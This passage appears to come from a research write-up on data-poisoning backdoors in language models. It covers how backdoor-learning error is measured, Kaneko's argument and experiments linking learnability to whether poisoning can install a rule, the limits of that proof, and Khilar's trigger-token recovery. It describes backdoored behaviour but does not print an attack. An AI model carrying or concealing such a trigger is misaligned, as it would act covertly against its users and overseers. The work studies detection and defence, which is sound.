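If a tenth of all inputs contain the trigger, a model that fails to show the backdoor behaviour on 2% of them and shows it on 1% of the others has an error of 0.2% + 0.9% = 1.1%. Because both kinds of error count, a model that always shows the behaviour is not counted as having learned the rule.

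A rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn is therefore also too hard to install by poisoning. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, ASR and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When the key made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

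The result requires the defender to have labelled examples with and without the trigger, drawn from the same distribution as the attacker's, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. The proof also does not cover cases where someone optimises poisoned inputs using the secret rule or has any control over the weights or the random choices in training.

Kaneko's result also concerns only reconstructing the rule. Rerunning the training gives the defender a second model that responds to the trigger, but does not identify which weights in the first model respond to it. Khilar describes the token-recovery results as an example of Kaneko's claim, but Khilar's method finds one token of the phrase without any triggered examples, while Kaneko's argument requires many labelled examples to recover the whole rule. Neither result shows that a backdoor learned from poisoned data occupies a set of weights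 that a mask can isolate.
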